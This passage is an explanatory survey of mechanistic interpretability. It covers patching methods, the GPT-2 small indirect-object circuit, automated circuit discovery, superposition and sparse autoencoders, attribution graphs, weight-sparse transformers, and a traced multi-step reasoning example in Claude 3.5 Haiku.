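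Activation patching uses the same substitution with a carefully chosen second text. If the two texts differ in one respect, the change in the output shows whether the head carries information about that difference. In an example with invented numbers, the clean text is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the corrupted text has three unrelated names in the same places. The measure, m, is the logit difference, the score (logit) of "Mary" as the next token minus the score of "John". It is 4.0 on the clean text and 0.5 on the corrupted one. A researcher runs the model on the clean text but gives one head the output it had on the corrupted text. If m falls to 2.6, that head's effect is −1.4.

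This number includes every route by which the head influences the prediction. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced for the circuit described below, isolates one route. The researcher first runs the clean text with the sending head set to its corrupted output and all other heads frozen at their clean outputs, and records the resulting value of a chosen receiver, such as a later head's query. The researcher then runs the clean text again, replacing only the receiver's value with the recorded one. If patching the route from the head to a later head's query lowers m by 1.1, and patching its direct route to the output lowers m by 0.3, the head acts mostly by changing where the later head attends.

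A model with tens of thousands of connections needs as many runs to test each one. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from the slope (gradient) of m with respect to each activation, a:

change in m ≈ (a_corrupted − a_clean) · ∂m/∂a

Suppose our head outputs two numbers, 2.0 and 1.0 on the clean text and 0.0 and 1.5 on the corrupted text, and the gradients are 0.6 and −0.2. The estimate is −2.0 × 0.6 + 0.5 × (−0.2) = −1.3, close to the exact −1.4. For connections, the calculation multiplies the change in the sending component's output by the gradient at the receiving component's input. According to the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to rank every connection.

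The estimate is first-order, so it is inaccurate where the response is strongly curved. For example, when a head already gives nearly all its attention to one position, a small change in the scores has almost no effect and the gradient is close to zero, even if a large change would redirect the head entirely. A common remedy is integrated gradients, which averages the gradient at several points between the corrupted and clean inputs.

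Having chosen a circuit, the researcher ablates everything outside it and measures its faithfulness, which is how closely it reproduces the full model's behaviour. Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing circuit-finding methods, use the ratio

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing))

where m(nothing) is the result with every component ablated. In the example, replacing every component's output with its corrupted value gives 0.5. If a circuit of a few heads gives 3.3, its faithfulness is (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 0.8. A circuit can also score above 1. One that omits heads which lower Mary's score might reach 4.7, for a faithfulness of 1.2, and it would then do the task better than the model it is supposed to explain.

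### How GPT-2 small picks the right name

The best-known circuit in a language model completes sentences like the one about Mary and John. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads each, predicts "Mary", the indirect object. They generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 examples, the model gave the indirect object a higher probability than the subject 99.3 per cent of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

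One simple procedure for the task is to find all the names, discard any that occurs twice and output the one left over. Wang and colleagues argue that 26 heads carry out something like it:

| Group | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | Record, just after the first "John", that "John" came before |
| Induction heads | 4 | Detect at the second "John" that the name has occurred already |
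| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | Do the same by attending directly to the first "John" |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Steer the name movers away from "John" (S is the subject) |
| Name mover heads | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Copy the name when the name movers are missing |

Wang and colleagues found the circuit by working backwards from the output with path patching, using sentences with three unrelated names as the corrupted texts. They began by patching the direct route from each head to the final scores. Patching three heads in the late layers sharply lowered the logit difference, and they called these heads name movers. The name movers gave "Mary" 0.59 of their attention on average. To check that these heads copy names in general, the researchers fed name tokens straight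 through the heads' OV matrices. The name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, against less than 20 per cent for an average head. Patching two other heads raised the logit difference. These negative name movers suppress whatever name they attend to, and the researchers speculate that this hedges against a high loss when the model is wrong.

The next step was to explain why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not to "John". Patching the routes into their queries revealed four S-inhibition heads, which attend from the end of the sentence to the second "John". With these patched, the name movers paid more attention to the first "John". The S-inhibition heads could be passing on which name to avoid or which position to avoid. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues took the heads' outputs from altered sentences, in which one signal was reversed or randomised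 and the other left intact. A simple sum fitted the resulting logit differences, with an average error of 7 per cent of the normal value:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position signal + 0.99 × name signal

Each signal is 1 when correct, −1 when reversed, and 0 for a random name. Position matters more than the name itself. When both signals were reversed, the measured difference was −3.16, so the model preferred "John" about as strongly as it had preferred "Mary".

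Patching the values of the S-inhibition heads identified earlier heads, active at the second "John", that feed into them. Some of these attend to the first "John", and others attend to the token after it, as an induction head would. Tests on random tokens confirmed that the two main heads of the second kind were induction heads, and patching their keys revealed the previous-token heads they rely on. In this circuit, the induction heads mark the position of the first "John", a role that could not have been predicted from their behavior on random tokens alone.

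### Three tests, and heads that fill in for others

To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of each head outside it with that head's average output over sentences with unrelated names, and left the MLPs in place. The logit difference was 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, so the circuit achieved 87 per cent of the model's performance.

If a model computes the same answer twice in parallel, a circuit containing only one copy can be perfectly faithful yet describe only half of what happens. GPT-2 small has this kind of redundancy. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the logit difference dropped by only 5 per cent, because other heads had changed their behaviour and were now writing the correct name. The researchers called the eight with the largest effect backup name movers. Before the ablation, four of these had behaved much like name movers, and the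 rest had done various other things. Wang and colleagues suggest that the backups arose from dropout, the random disabling of parts of the network during training, but they did not test this.

They therefore added a test of completeness. If C is the circuit, M the model, K any set of heads in the circuit, and F the average logit difference, then

incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

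should be small for every K. A complete circuit breaks in the same way as the model whenever both lose the same parts. Twenty-six heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to try, so Wang and colleagues sampled. Random sets and whole groups of heads gave small scores. A search that built up K one head at a time to make the score as bad as possible found sets with a score of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the full logit difference. The sets mixed heads from several groups and had no obvious interpretation. The circuit is thus incomplete in some way that nobody has identified.

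The third test, minimality, checks whether every head in the circuit is needed. For each head, the researchers looked for a set of other heads whose removal made that head's contribution visible. All 26 heads passed, though some changed the logit difference by only about 1 per cent of its original value.

A smaller circuit of 13 heads, without backup or negative name movers, shows why the extra tests are necessary. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's, closer than the full circuit's. But it was much easier to prove incomplete, because removing the same groups of heads from both the circuit and the model severely impaired the circuit while the model still worked.

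Wang and colleagues also used their account to make the model fail. If the circuit relies on detecting the repeated name, then repeating the other name as well should cause errors. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before "John gave a bottle of milk to", and the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. Inserting a sentence about John instead had no such effect. This supports their account, although they acknowledge that someone could have thought of the trick without knowing the circuit.

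### Automating the search

Path patching by hand took a team many rounds of experiments for one narrow task. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the patching with an algorithm called ACDC. It starts at the output and works backwards through the model's connections, called edges. For each edge, it substitutes the corrupted activation and measures how much the output changes. If the change is below a threshold, it permanently deletes the edge. ACDC recovered most of the parts of known circuits that researchers had found by hand, and all of the circuit in some toy models. It also produced an outline of how GPT-2 small chooses between "he" and "she".

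ACDC still needs a separate run for each edge. Syed and colleagues (2023) replaced these runs with the gradient estimate in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*. Their method, edge attribution patching (EAP), scores all edges at once and keeps the highest-scoring ones. EAP cannot use the measure of change that Conmy and colleagues recommended, the divergence between the original and altered predictions. This divergence is at its minimum of zero before anything changes, so its gradient there is zero and every edge would score zero.

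In 2024, Hanna and colleagues added integrated gradients to EAP to make EAP-IG, which has become the standard method. In the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, it did best on average across four models and several tasks. One of their scores is the average distance between a circuit's faithfulness and 1 over a range of circuit sizes, so 0 is perfect. On the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, random circuits scored 0.75, EAP-IG 0.03 and exact patching of every edge 0.02. On the same task in the small model Qwen-2.5, exact patching scored 0.49 and EAP-IG 0.02, but Mueller and colleagues had used fewer examples for exact patching because it is so slow. They also note that exact patching, like attribution patching, measures the effect of removing each edge alone, which may not predict the effect of removing thousands together, as is clear with backup heads.

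Later work has mostly refined EAP-IG or combined it with other methods. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on an open competition that used the same benchmark. One team averaged the scores of four methods, and its circuits performed the tasks best. Another discarded edges whose effect changed sign from one sample of examples to the next, and its circuits were usually closest to the full model. Its improvements were small because the baseline's distance from the full model was already near zero on many tasks. On multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1, the second team did much worse than the baseline (a distance of 0.45 against 0.14).

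Other papers have tried to correct or replace the gradient. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) traces some errors to softmax. When a head reduces its attention to one position, softmax increases its attention to the others. If those carry the same information, the output barely changes, so the gradient understates the importance of all these positions. The paper's correction achieved the best results on circuit finding when it appeared. *RelP* (2025) replaces the gradient with a different backward calculation, which matched exact patching more closely than attribution patching did, particularly for MLPs.

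No newer method had clearly displaced EAP-IG by late 2026. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) uses it on models of up to 4 billion parameters, keeping the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 85 per cent. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, runs it on six families of models with only the model's name changed. The main alternatives are faster or can be reused on new behaviours. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) presents a method with similar accuracy that takes a third of the time. In *MechRL* (2026), a single program trained to prune GPT-2 small for twelve behaviours also found a faithful circuit for a behaviour that was not in its training. A circuit's score can depend heavily on how the rest of the model is switched off. On the Mary-and-John task in a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, *CircuitKIT* reports an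 EAP-IG circuit that scored a perfect 1.00 with patching but only 0.35 with zero ablation.

These programs return a list of edges. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) notes that people are still largely needed to work out what each part does. For the name circuit, researchers did this with the copying tests and the altered sentences.

### Lesions, silencing and self-repair

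To learn what a brain region does, neuroscientists can destroy it permanently or silence it temporarily with drugs or light. Ablating an attention head is closer to silencing, since the researcher can restore the head at any time. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) calls its ablations "artificial optogenetics", after the technique for controlling neurons with light. In the small transformer it studies, cutting the direct connection from the first-layer heads to the output lowered accuracy by only 0.01 per cent at the end of training, although the model had relied on that connection earlier in training.

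In animals, temporarily silencing a brain region and destroying it can lead to opposite conclusions about what the region does. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) discusses a 2015 experiment by Otchy and colleagues on the zebra finch, a songbird. Silencing one of the bird's song regions disrupted its singing immediately. Destroying the region also disrupted the song, but the bird later recovered it. If the song depended on a computation that only this region could perform, it should not have come back. Hu and colleagues' explanation is that sudden silencing also upsets the circuits that receive the region's signals, so the experiment does not isolate what the region itself does.

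Zero ablation, which sets a head's output to zero, can make the head seem more important to a task than it is, as a lesion can with a brain region. The behaviour may break because later layers rely on a constant in the head's output, even if the head contributed nothing specific to the task. Mean ablation reduces this risk by replacing the output with its average, which preserves the constant. A surgeon has no comparable way to remove a brain region's information while keeping its average activity.

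Self-repair creates the opposite error by making important heads seem unimportant. The name movers normally write the answer, yet removing them lowers performance by only 5 per cent. Rushing and Nanda (2024), cited by Hu and colleagues, found that later components often partly compensate for a missing head, by an amount that varies from one text to the next. The average effect of removing a head can therefore hide large differences between texts.

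The finch and the transformer recover differently, though. The bird's song returned over time, during which its brain could change. GPT-2 small compensates within a single run, with its weights fixed, so the backup must already have been in the trained weights. A small effect from ablating part of a transformer is therefore evidence of existing redundancy. The bird's recovery shows that its brain can come to sing without the lesioned region, but not how much the region contributed before the damage.

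Removing parts in combination can expose redundancy in both artificial networks and brains. Hu and colleagues describe experiments by Li and colleagues (2016) on mice that had to remember a planned movement during a short delay. Neurons in a motor area on both sides of the brain stay active during the delay. When the experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to the normal pattern. When they silenced both, the pattern had not returned by the end of the delay. Either side could evidently maintain the plan and restore it in the other, which silencing one side alone would not have shown.

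## How are circuits traced when one neuron responds to unrelated things?

A weight between two neurons is easy to interpret only if each neuron responds to one kind of thing. InceptionV1 has a neuron that responds to both cats and cars. A positive weight from it to a later neuron might help the network recognise cats or cars, or it might help with cats but interfere with cars. If two neurons each respond to five unrelated things, nobody can recover the strengths of the 25 possible connections from the one weight between them.

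Wang and colleagues avoided this problem in GPT-2 small by treating whole attention heads as the parts of their circuit and leaving the MLPs in place. This gives a coarse picture, because one head can do many unrelated jobs on different texts. Looking at individual MLP neurons doesn't help much either. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) note in *Toy Models of Superposition* that neurons with one clear meaning seem to be rare in language models.

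In 2020, Olah and colleagues suggested two ways to deal with polysemantic neurons. Researchers could "unfold" a trained network, separating these neurons into pure features, or they could train networks that don't form polysemantic neurons. Most later work has taken the first approach.

### Storing three features in two neurons

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out that a layer with more features than neurons cannot give each feature its own neuron, so some neurons must respond to several features. Superposition is the hypothesis that networks routinely fit more features than neurons into a layer by giving the features overlapping directions.

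Suppose that a layer has two neurons and stores three features, whose directions are 120 degrees apart:

feature 1 = (1, 0)

feature 2 = (−0.5, 0.87)

feature 3 = (−0.5, −0.87)

To read a feature back, the next layer multiplies each neuron's activation by the matching number in the feature's direction, adds the products and applies a ReLU. When only feature 1 is present, at strength 1, the neurons' activations are (1, 0). The three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and the ReLU turns them into the correct strengths of 1, 0 and 0. When features 1 and 2 are both present, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87) and the readings after the ReLU are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so each feature appears at half its true strength. When all three are present, the activations cancel to (0, 0) and all three features read as 0.

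The scheme therefore works only if the features rarely occur together. If each of three features is independently present on 5 per cent of inputs, two or more occur together on 0.7 per cent of inputs, but this rises to 50 per cent if each feature is present on half of inputs.

Packing in more features causes interference even when only one is present. With five features spaced 72 degrees apart, a feature at strength 1 produces a false reading of 0.31 for each of its two neighbours. A bias of −0.31 removes the false readings but also lowers the correct one to 0.69.

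Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce superposition. They trained small networks to compress a list of features, x, into fewer dimensions and then recover it:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of W is one feature's direction. The loss was the squared error for each feature, weighted by the importance the experimenters gave it. With five features and two dimensions, a network trained on features that were usually present stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were rare, the network stored more than two features, in overlapping directions. Networks without the ReLU never did this, however rare the features were.

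The ReLU matters because it can discard small errors. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the simplest case, in which two features are stored in one dimension. Any purely linear reading misses at least half the variation in each feature, but a reading with a ReLU recovers almost all of it in both as the features become rarer.

These are toy networks, and Elhage and colleagues warned that it was very unclear how far the results apply to real ones. Polysemantic neurons also don't prove superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that a layer with no more features than neurons still has polysemantic neurons if the features' directions are at right angles to one another but don't line up with the neurons.

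In a related arrangement that neuroscientists call a population code, many neurons jointly carry information. Hu and colleagues cite a 2013 study of the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, in which researchers could still decode the variables of a task from the population after excluding the individually selective neurons. A population code is not necessarily superposition, because neurons can carry information jointly even when there are no more features than neurons.

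### Sparse autoencoders

A researcher who knew the directions of a layer's features could read the features back. In a trained network nobody knows them, so researchers estimate them from a large sample of the layer's activations. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which two groups, Bricken and colleagues and Cunningham and colleagues, applied to language models in 2023. In its basic form,

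z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_F)

Here h is the layer's activations at one position in a text, z is a much longer list of feature strengths, and ĥ is the approximation of h rebuilt from z. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and the columns together form the dictionary. The first part of the loss penalises the difference between h and ĥ, and the second penalises using many features at once. The number α sets the balance between them.

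The three-feature example shows why the second part is necessary. Because the three directions add up to zero, the activations (1, 0) equal feature 1 alone, but also twice feature 1 plus feature 2 plus feature 3. Both descriptions rebuild the activations perfectly. The strengths add up to 1 in the first description and 4 in the second, so the first, which is correct, gets the smaller penalty. A common variant, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest strengths.

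Barez and colleagues trace the method to research on vision, specifically the 1996 work on sparse coding by Olshausen and Field, who looked for a set of small patterns that could be combined, a few at a time, to rebuild patches of natural photographs. They found short stripes at particular positions and orientations, much like the receptive fields of Hubel and Wiesel's simple cells. They offered this as an explanation of the visual cortex, which might itself use a sparse code. In a language model, by contrast, researchers attach the SAE from outside as a measuring instrument. Its success there is evidence that the same mathematics is useful for both kinds of network, but not that the model and the cortex have the same features.

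### From representations to computations

An SAE finds the features in a layer but does not show how the network computes them. An MLP connects the features before it to those after it through thousands of polysemantic neurons, each with a nonlinear step. Researchers can replace the MLP with a transcoder, which has the same form as an SAE but learns to predict the MLP's output from the MLP's input instead of rebuilding its own input. Each transcoder feature reads a direction from the residual stream and writes a direction back, so researchers can work out how strongly one feature drives a later one without going through the original neurons.

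In March 2025, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended this to all layers at once. They work at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models. Their cross-layer transcoder has features that read from the residual stream at one layer and write to the outputs of the MLPs at that layer and every later one:

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc,ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = W_dec,1→ℓ a₁ + W_dec,2→ℓ a₂ + … + W_dec,ℓ→ℓ a_ℓ

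Here x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a_ℓ contains the strengths of that layer's features, and ŷ_ℓ is the prediction of the MLP's output. JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. The loss again combines squared error, summed over the layers, with a penalty on active features.

Language models often strengthen the same piece of information over several layers. On a prompt about capital cities, ordinary transcoders produced a chain of seven features that all represented Copenhagen, while cross-layer transcoders needed only features in the first layer. The average path from input to output fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3. But the shorter diagram omits an interaction that ordinary transcoders showed, in which features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforced each other. If the original model does the same, the shorter diagram is wrong about how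 the model reaches its answer.

### Making an attribution graph

An attribution graph shows which features raised or lowered the activation of others as a model produced its output for a single prompt. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate the method with a small 18-layer model that completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG".

They start with a replacement model, in which the cross-layer transcoder replaces all the MLPs. With their largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, which has 10 million features, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50 per cent of test prompts. The test excluded easy predictions by using only prompts where the original predicted the next token correctly but with a probability below 80 per cent. Even so, a model that differs from the original half the time is a poor basis for explaining it.

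They therefore build a corrected version, the local replacement model, for each prompt. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, the factors by which it rescales the residual stream, and the difference between each MLP's true output and the transcoder's prediction. In the corrected model, they fix the attention patterns and rescaling factors at their recorded values and add the differences back as error nodes. These corrections guarantee that its output matches the original's exactly, so the match is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

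With attention and rescaling frozen, everything between one feature and the next is multiplication and addition. The effect of a source feature s on a target feature t is then a single number, the edge between them:

edge(s → t) = a_s × w(s → t)

w(s → t) = sum over layers ℓ of d_s,ℓᵀ J_ℓ e_t

In these formulas, a_s is the strength of the source feature, d_s,ℓ is what it writes at layer ℓ, and e_t is the direction the target reads. The sum runs from the source's layer to the one before the target's. The matrix J_ℓ adds up every route from the source to the target, whether directly along the residual stream or through the frozen attention heads.

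A feature's input, before the threshold is applied, is the sum of its incoming edges. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature for "say D next" receives 4.0 × 0.5 = 2.0 from a feature for the word "Digital", −0.6 from a feature for a different letter and 0.3 from an error node. Its input is 1.7, and if its threshold is 1.0, the feature activates with a value of 1.7. The error node supplies 0.3 of that input, but nobody can say what the node represents or trace it further back.

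A full graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the active features, the errors and the possible outputs. Around a hundred features are active at each token, so even a short prompt can have millions of edges. To prune the graph, Ameisen and colleagues rescale the sizes of the edges into each node so that they add up to 1, put them in a matrix A, and compute

influence = A + A² + A³ + …

The first term counts direct edges, the second counts two-step paths, and so on. If a feature supplies half of a node's input, and that node supplies two-fifths of the output's input, the feature's influence on the output by that route is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Keeping the nodes that carry about 80 per cent of the influence on the output leaves roughly 10 per cent of the nodes and 0.2 per cent of the edges.

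The remaining graph can still have hundreds of nodes, so the researchers group similar features by hand. For example, three features are active on the word "Digital", each for different capitalisation or contexts. Only the first letter matters for an acronym, and all three features drive the same later ones, so the researchers put them in one group, called a supernode. In the finished diagram, the groups for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each drive features for saying their first letter in the right position, and these lead to "DAG". The researchers tried to automate the grouping, but no method covered every case they needed.

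### Checking the graph against the original model

An attribution graph is a hypothesis about the original model, so Ameisen and colleagues test it on that model. They change the strength of a group of features, usually to the negative of its normal value, and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. In the acronym example, suppressing the features for either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the features for saying "DA".

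Across many prompts, researchers compared the graph's estimate of one feature's influence on another with the actual effect of ablating the first feature. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean the graph ranked the effects perfectly. They also made the same changes in the local replacement model and in the original. One layer later, the two models responded in similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.

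The graphs are therefore reasonably accurate for nearby effects but less so for distant ones. The tests on individual prompts are also lenient, because the researchers usually changed whole groups of features at once, mainly checked whether the effects went in the right direction, and chose the range of layers that produced the largest effect.

Sometimes the graph explains almost nothing. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a larger commercial model, a malware request with scrambled spelling and capitals, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so they could not trace why the model refused. The graphs also include only active features, so they miss cases where one feature mattered because it kept another silent, unless a researcher already suspects this and adds the silent feature.

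Tracing one prompt at a time is a compromise. In principle, the fixed weights between a transcoder's features would describe the circuits for every prompt. But millions of features share the same residual stream, so their directions overlap, and two features that never occur together can have a large weight between them. These interference weights have no effect on what the network does. For a feature that leads the 18-layer model to name a game, many of the largest weights came from features with no clear connection to games. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, say that avoiding such weights was their main reason for studying attribution graphs. Weighting each connection by how often the two features are active together removes many interference weights, but it also removes connections through which one feature consistently suppresses another.

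### Putting attention back

Freezing the attention patterns makes the edges simple, but the graph then cannot show why a head attended where it did. Ameisen and colleagues demonstrated this with a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches "Aunt" again, which Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph contains an edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output, but it does not show the match between the two occurrences of "Aunt". Elhage and colleagues had explained this matching step in 2021 for two-layer models.

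Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled this gap four months later. A head's score for a pair of positions depends on the residual stream at both, through the matrix W_QK. If an SAE has rewritten the stream at each position as a sum of features, the score splits into a sum over pairs of features:

score = sum over i and j of a_i a_j (v_iᵀ W_QK v_j) + terms for biases and errors

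Feature i, with strength a_i and direction v_i, is at the position that attends, and feature j is at the position that might receive attention. Researchers can rank these feature pairs by size and look up what each feature represents.

Researchers also need to know which attention heads carried a given edge. This is difficult with transcoders because information can pass through a chain of heads between two features, and the number of possible chains grows exponentially with the number of layers. Kamath and colleagues placed an SAE on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge spans one layer and involves at most one head at a time, which makes each head's contribution easy to compute. However, this method loses the main advantage of transcoders, because edges that pass through an MLP are no longer linear.

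For "Aunt Sally", the relevant heads gave high attention scores when their queries and keys both contained features for the name of an aunt or uncle. Some heads also responded to names in general. When the researchers suppressed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features in the keys of these heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested common names for aunts instead. This required intervening on 3 to 10 per cent of the model's heads. When they froze the attention of all other heads, less than half as many were enough, probably because other heads otherwise compensate, as the backup name movers do in GPT-2 small. The method doesn't fully explain an attention pattern. Positions compete for a head's attention, so a head may attend to one position because something lowered the score of another, and researchers must look for such cases by hand.

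Researchers outside Anthropic can make these graphs too. Ameisen and colleagues published the code for their interface and guidance on training, and Kamath and colleagues invite others to add attention to an existing open-source tool for building graphs. Training the transcoder takes the most computation. For Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, Ameisen and colleagues estimate that this would take about 210 hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip, for the 2-billion-parameter version and about 3,800 hours for the 9-billion-parameter version.

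### Is there one correct dictionary?

All of these methods depend on the dictionary, and a different training run can produce a different dictionary. This is a serious objection to treating the features as the network's real parts.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, 2025) tested whether any dictionary could be a complete list of indivisible features. One experiment moved features from a large sparse autoencoder (SAE) into a smaller one. Some only duplicated what the smaller SAE already had, but others improved its reconstructions, so the smaller dictionary had been incomplete. Using a larger dictionary does not solve the problem, because its features may not be indivisible. When a second experiment trained an SAE on the feature directions of another SAE, many of those directions broke down into combinations of features from a smaller dictionary.

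Ameisen and colleagues had the same difficulty with transcoders. They wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all of them. Larger transcoders tended to have narrower features. Grouping features by hand is partly a way around this.

The features an SAE finds also depend on the random seed, which sets its starting weights. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, using the same data in the same order and changing only the seed. They counted a feature as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a feature pointing in a similar direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7). About 52 per cent of the features reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and about 10 per cent reappeared in at most 5 per cent. More training reduced that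 10 per cent only to about 8 per cent.

The unstable features were active less often and tended to respond to punctuation or fragments of words. Removing them damaged the model's predictions much less than removing stable features, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable ones. Together, the unstable features also occupied much the same region of activation space in every run. Each run may have described that region with different features, just as two people can describe the same flat field with different pairs of axes, neither of which is the correct one. To check that this could happen to an SAE, Gerasimov and colleagues made artificial data from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The other 80 reappeared in almost every run, but those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

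This is a good answer to the worry about seeds, though Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that it accounts for every unstable feature. It also fits Fel and colleagues' finding that InceptionV1's ten curve detectors all read from one continuous surface. It is a weaker answer to Leask, whose main concern is dictionary size. A researcher can reasonably treat a stable feature, or a stable group of directions, as something in the network, but how finely to divide it remains partly the researcher's choice.

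Plausible labels are weak evidence that a dictionary is right. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights. Few of the features were stable, but automatic labelling could still give them high scores for interpretability. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Korznikov and colleagues that compared fully trained SAEs with SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values. The latter scored nearly as well on several common tests.

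### Training a network with few connections

The other approach is to train a network whose parts are already separate. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this with transformers in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). After every training step, they set nearly all the entries in each weight matrix to zero, keeping only the largest. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remained. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which discourages the network from spreading one concept over many neurons.

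The models learned to predict Python code. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could perform it to a set standard when everything outside the circuit was replaced with its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense models that predicted code equally well. Deleting a circuit from the full model severely damaged its performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

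One task is to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes (here, single neurons and single channels of the residual stream or attention heads) and 9 connections. In the first layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, while another has a positive activation for double marks and a negative one for single marks. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output as its key, to find the opening mark, and the second's as its value, to copy the type. The two neurons and the head's two channels have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, including the 9 in the circuit, so a person can realistically inspect every one.

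A second circuit predicts whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It measures nesting depth by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text, and a later head compares the average with a threshold. Gao and colleagues predicted that this method would fail on long lists, where many other tokens dilute the average. The full model did fail in this way, and so did dense models of similar ability. Correctly predicting an unknown error in a different kind of network is stronger evidence for the account than labelling the circuit's parts.

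Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of the same ability. At a fixed size, removing more weights made the circuits simpler but the predictions worse. Larger models improved on both counts, but the researchers could not go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights and keep the circuits interpretable. In the harder tasks, some concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions. Gao and colleagues do not expect such models ever to match the most capable ones. Later work has examined the models in finer detail, as in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026). Other researchers try to extract sparse parts from a network's weights without these drawbacks, as in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026).

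Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with "bridges" at every layer that translate each model's activations into the other's. They then changed the sparse model's channel for quotation mark type from double to single and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to close the text with a single mark. A similar edit to whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. A bridged model is also a replacement model, so, like a transcoder, it may arrive at similar activations to the original without computing its answers in the same way.

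## What have traced circuits shown inside a working language model?

Researchers first used attribution graphs on a large scale to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features to trace how the model answered a range of short prompts. They then tested the graphs by suppressing or strengthening groups of features in Haiku itself. They labelled and grouped the features before measuring the effects, so they could not adjust the labels to fit the results.

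### A step that never appears in the text

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph shows that it identifies the state as Texas and then finds the capital of Texas, rather than just recalling a similar sentence it had memorised. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activate others that promote the names of capitals. Together, the Texas and capital-naming features raise the score of "Austin". The graph also has a path from Dallas to Austin that skips Texas.

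When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and Haiku named other state capitals, mainly Albany and Sacramento. In a stricter test, they replaced only the middle step, suppressing the Texas features and switching on California features taken from a prompt about Oakland. Haiku then answered "Sacramento" with a probability of 97 per cent, which a memorised sentence about Dallas would not explain. Swapping in features for China or the Byzantine Empire produced "Beijing" and "Constantinople", but the researchers had to amplify those features by a factor of eight, compared with two for California. They suggest that features for places other than US states fit less naturally into this circuit.

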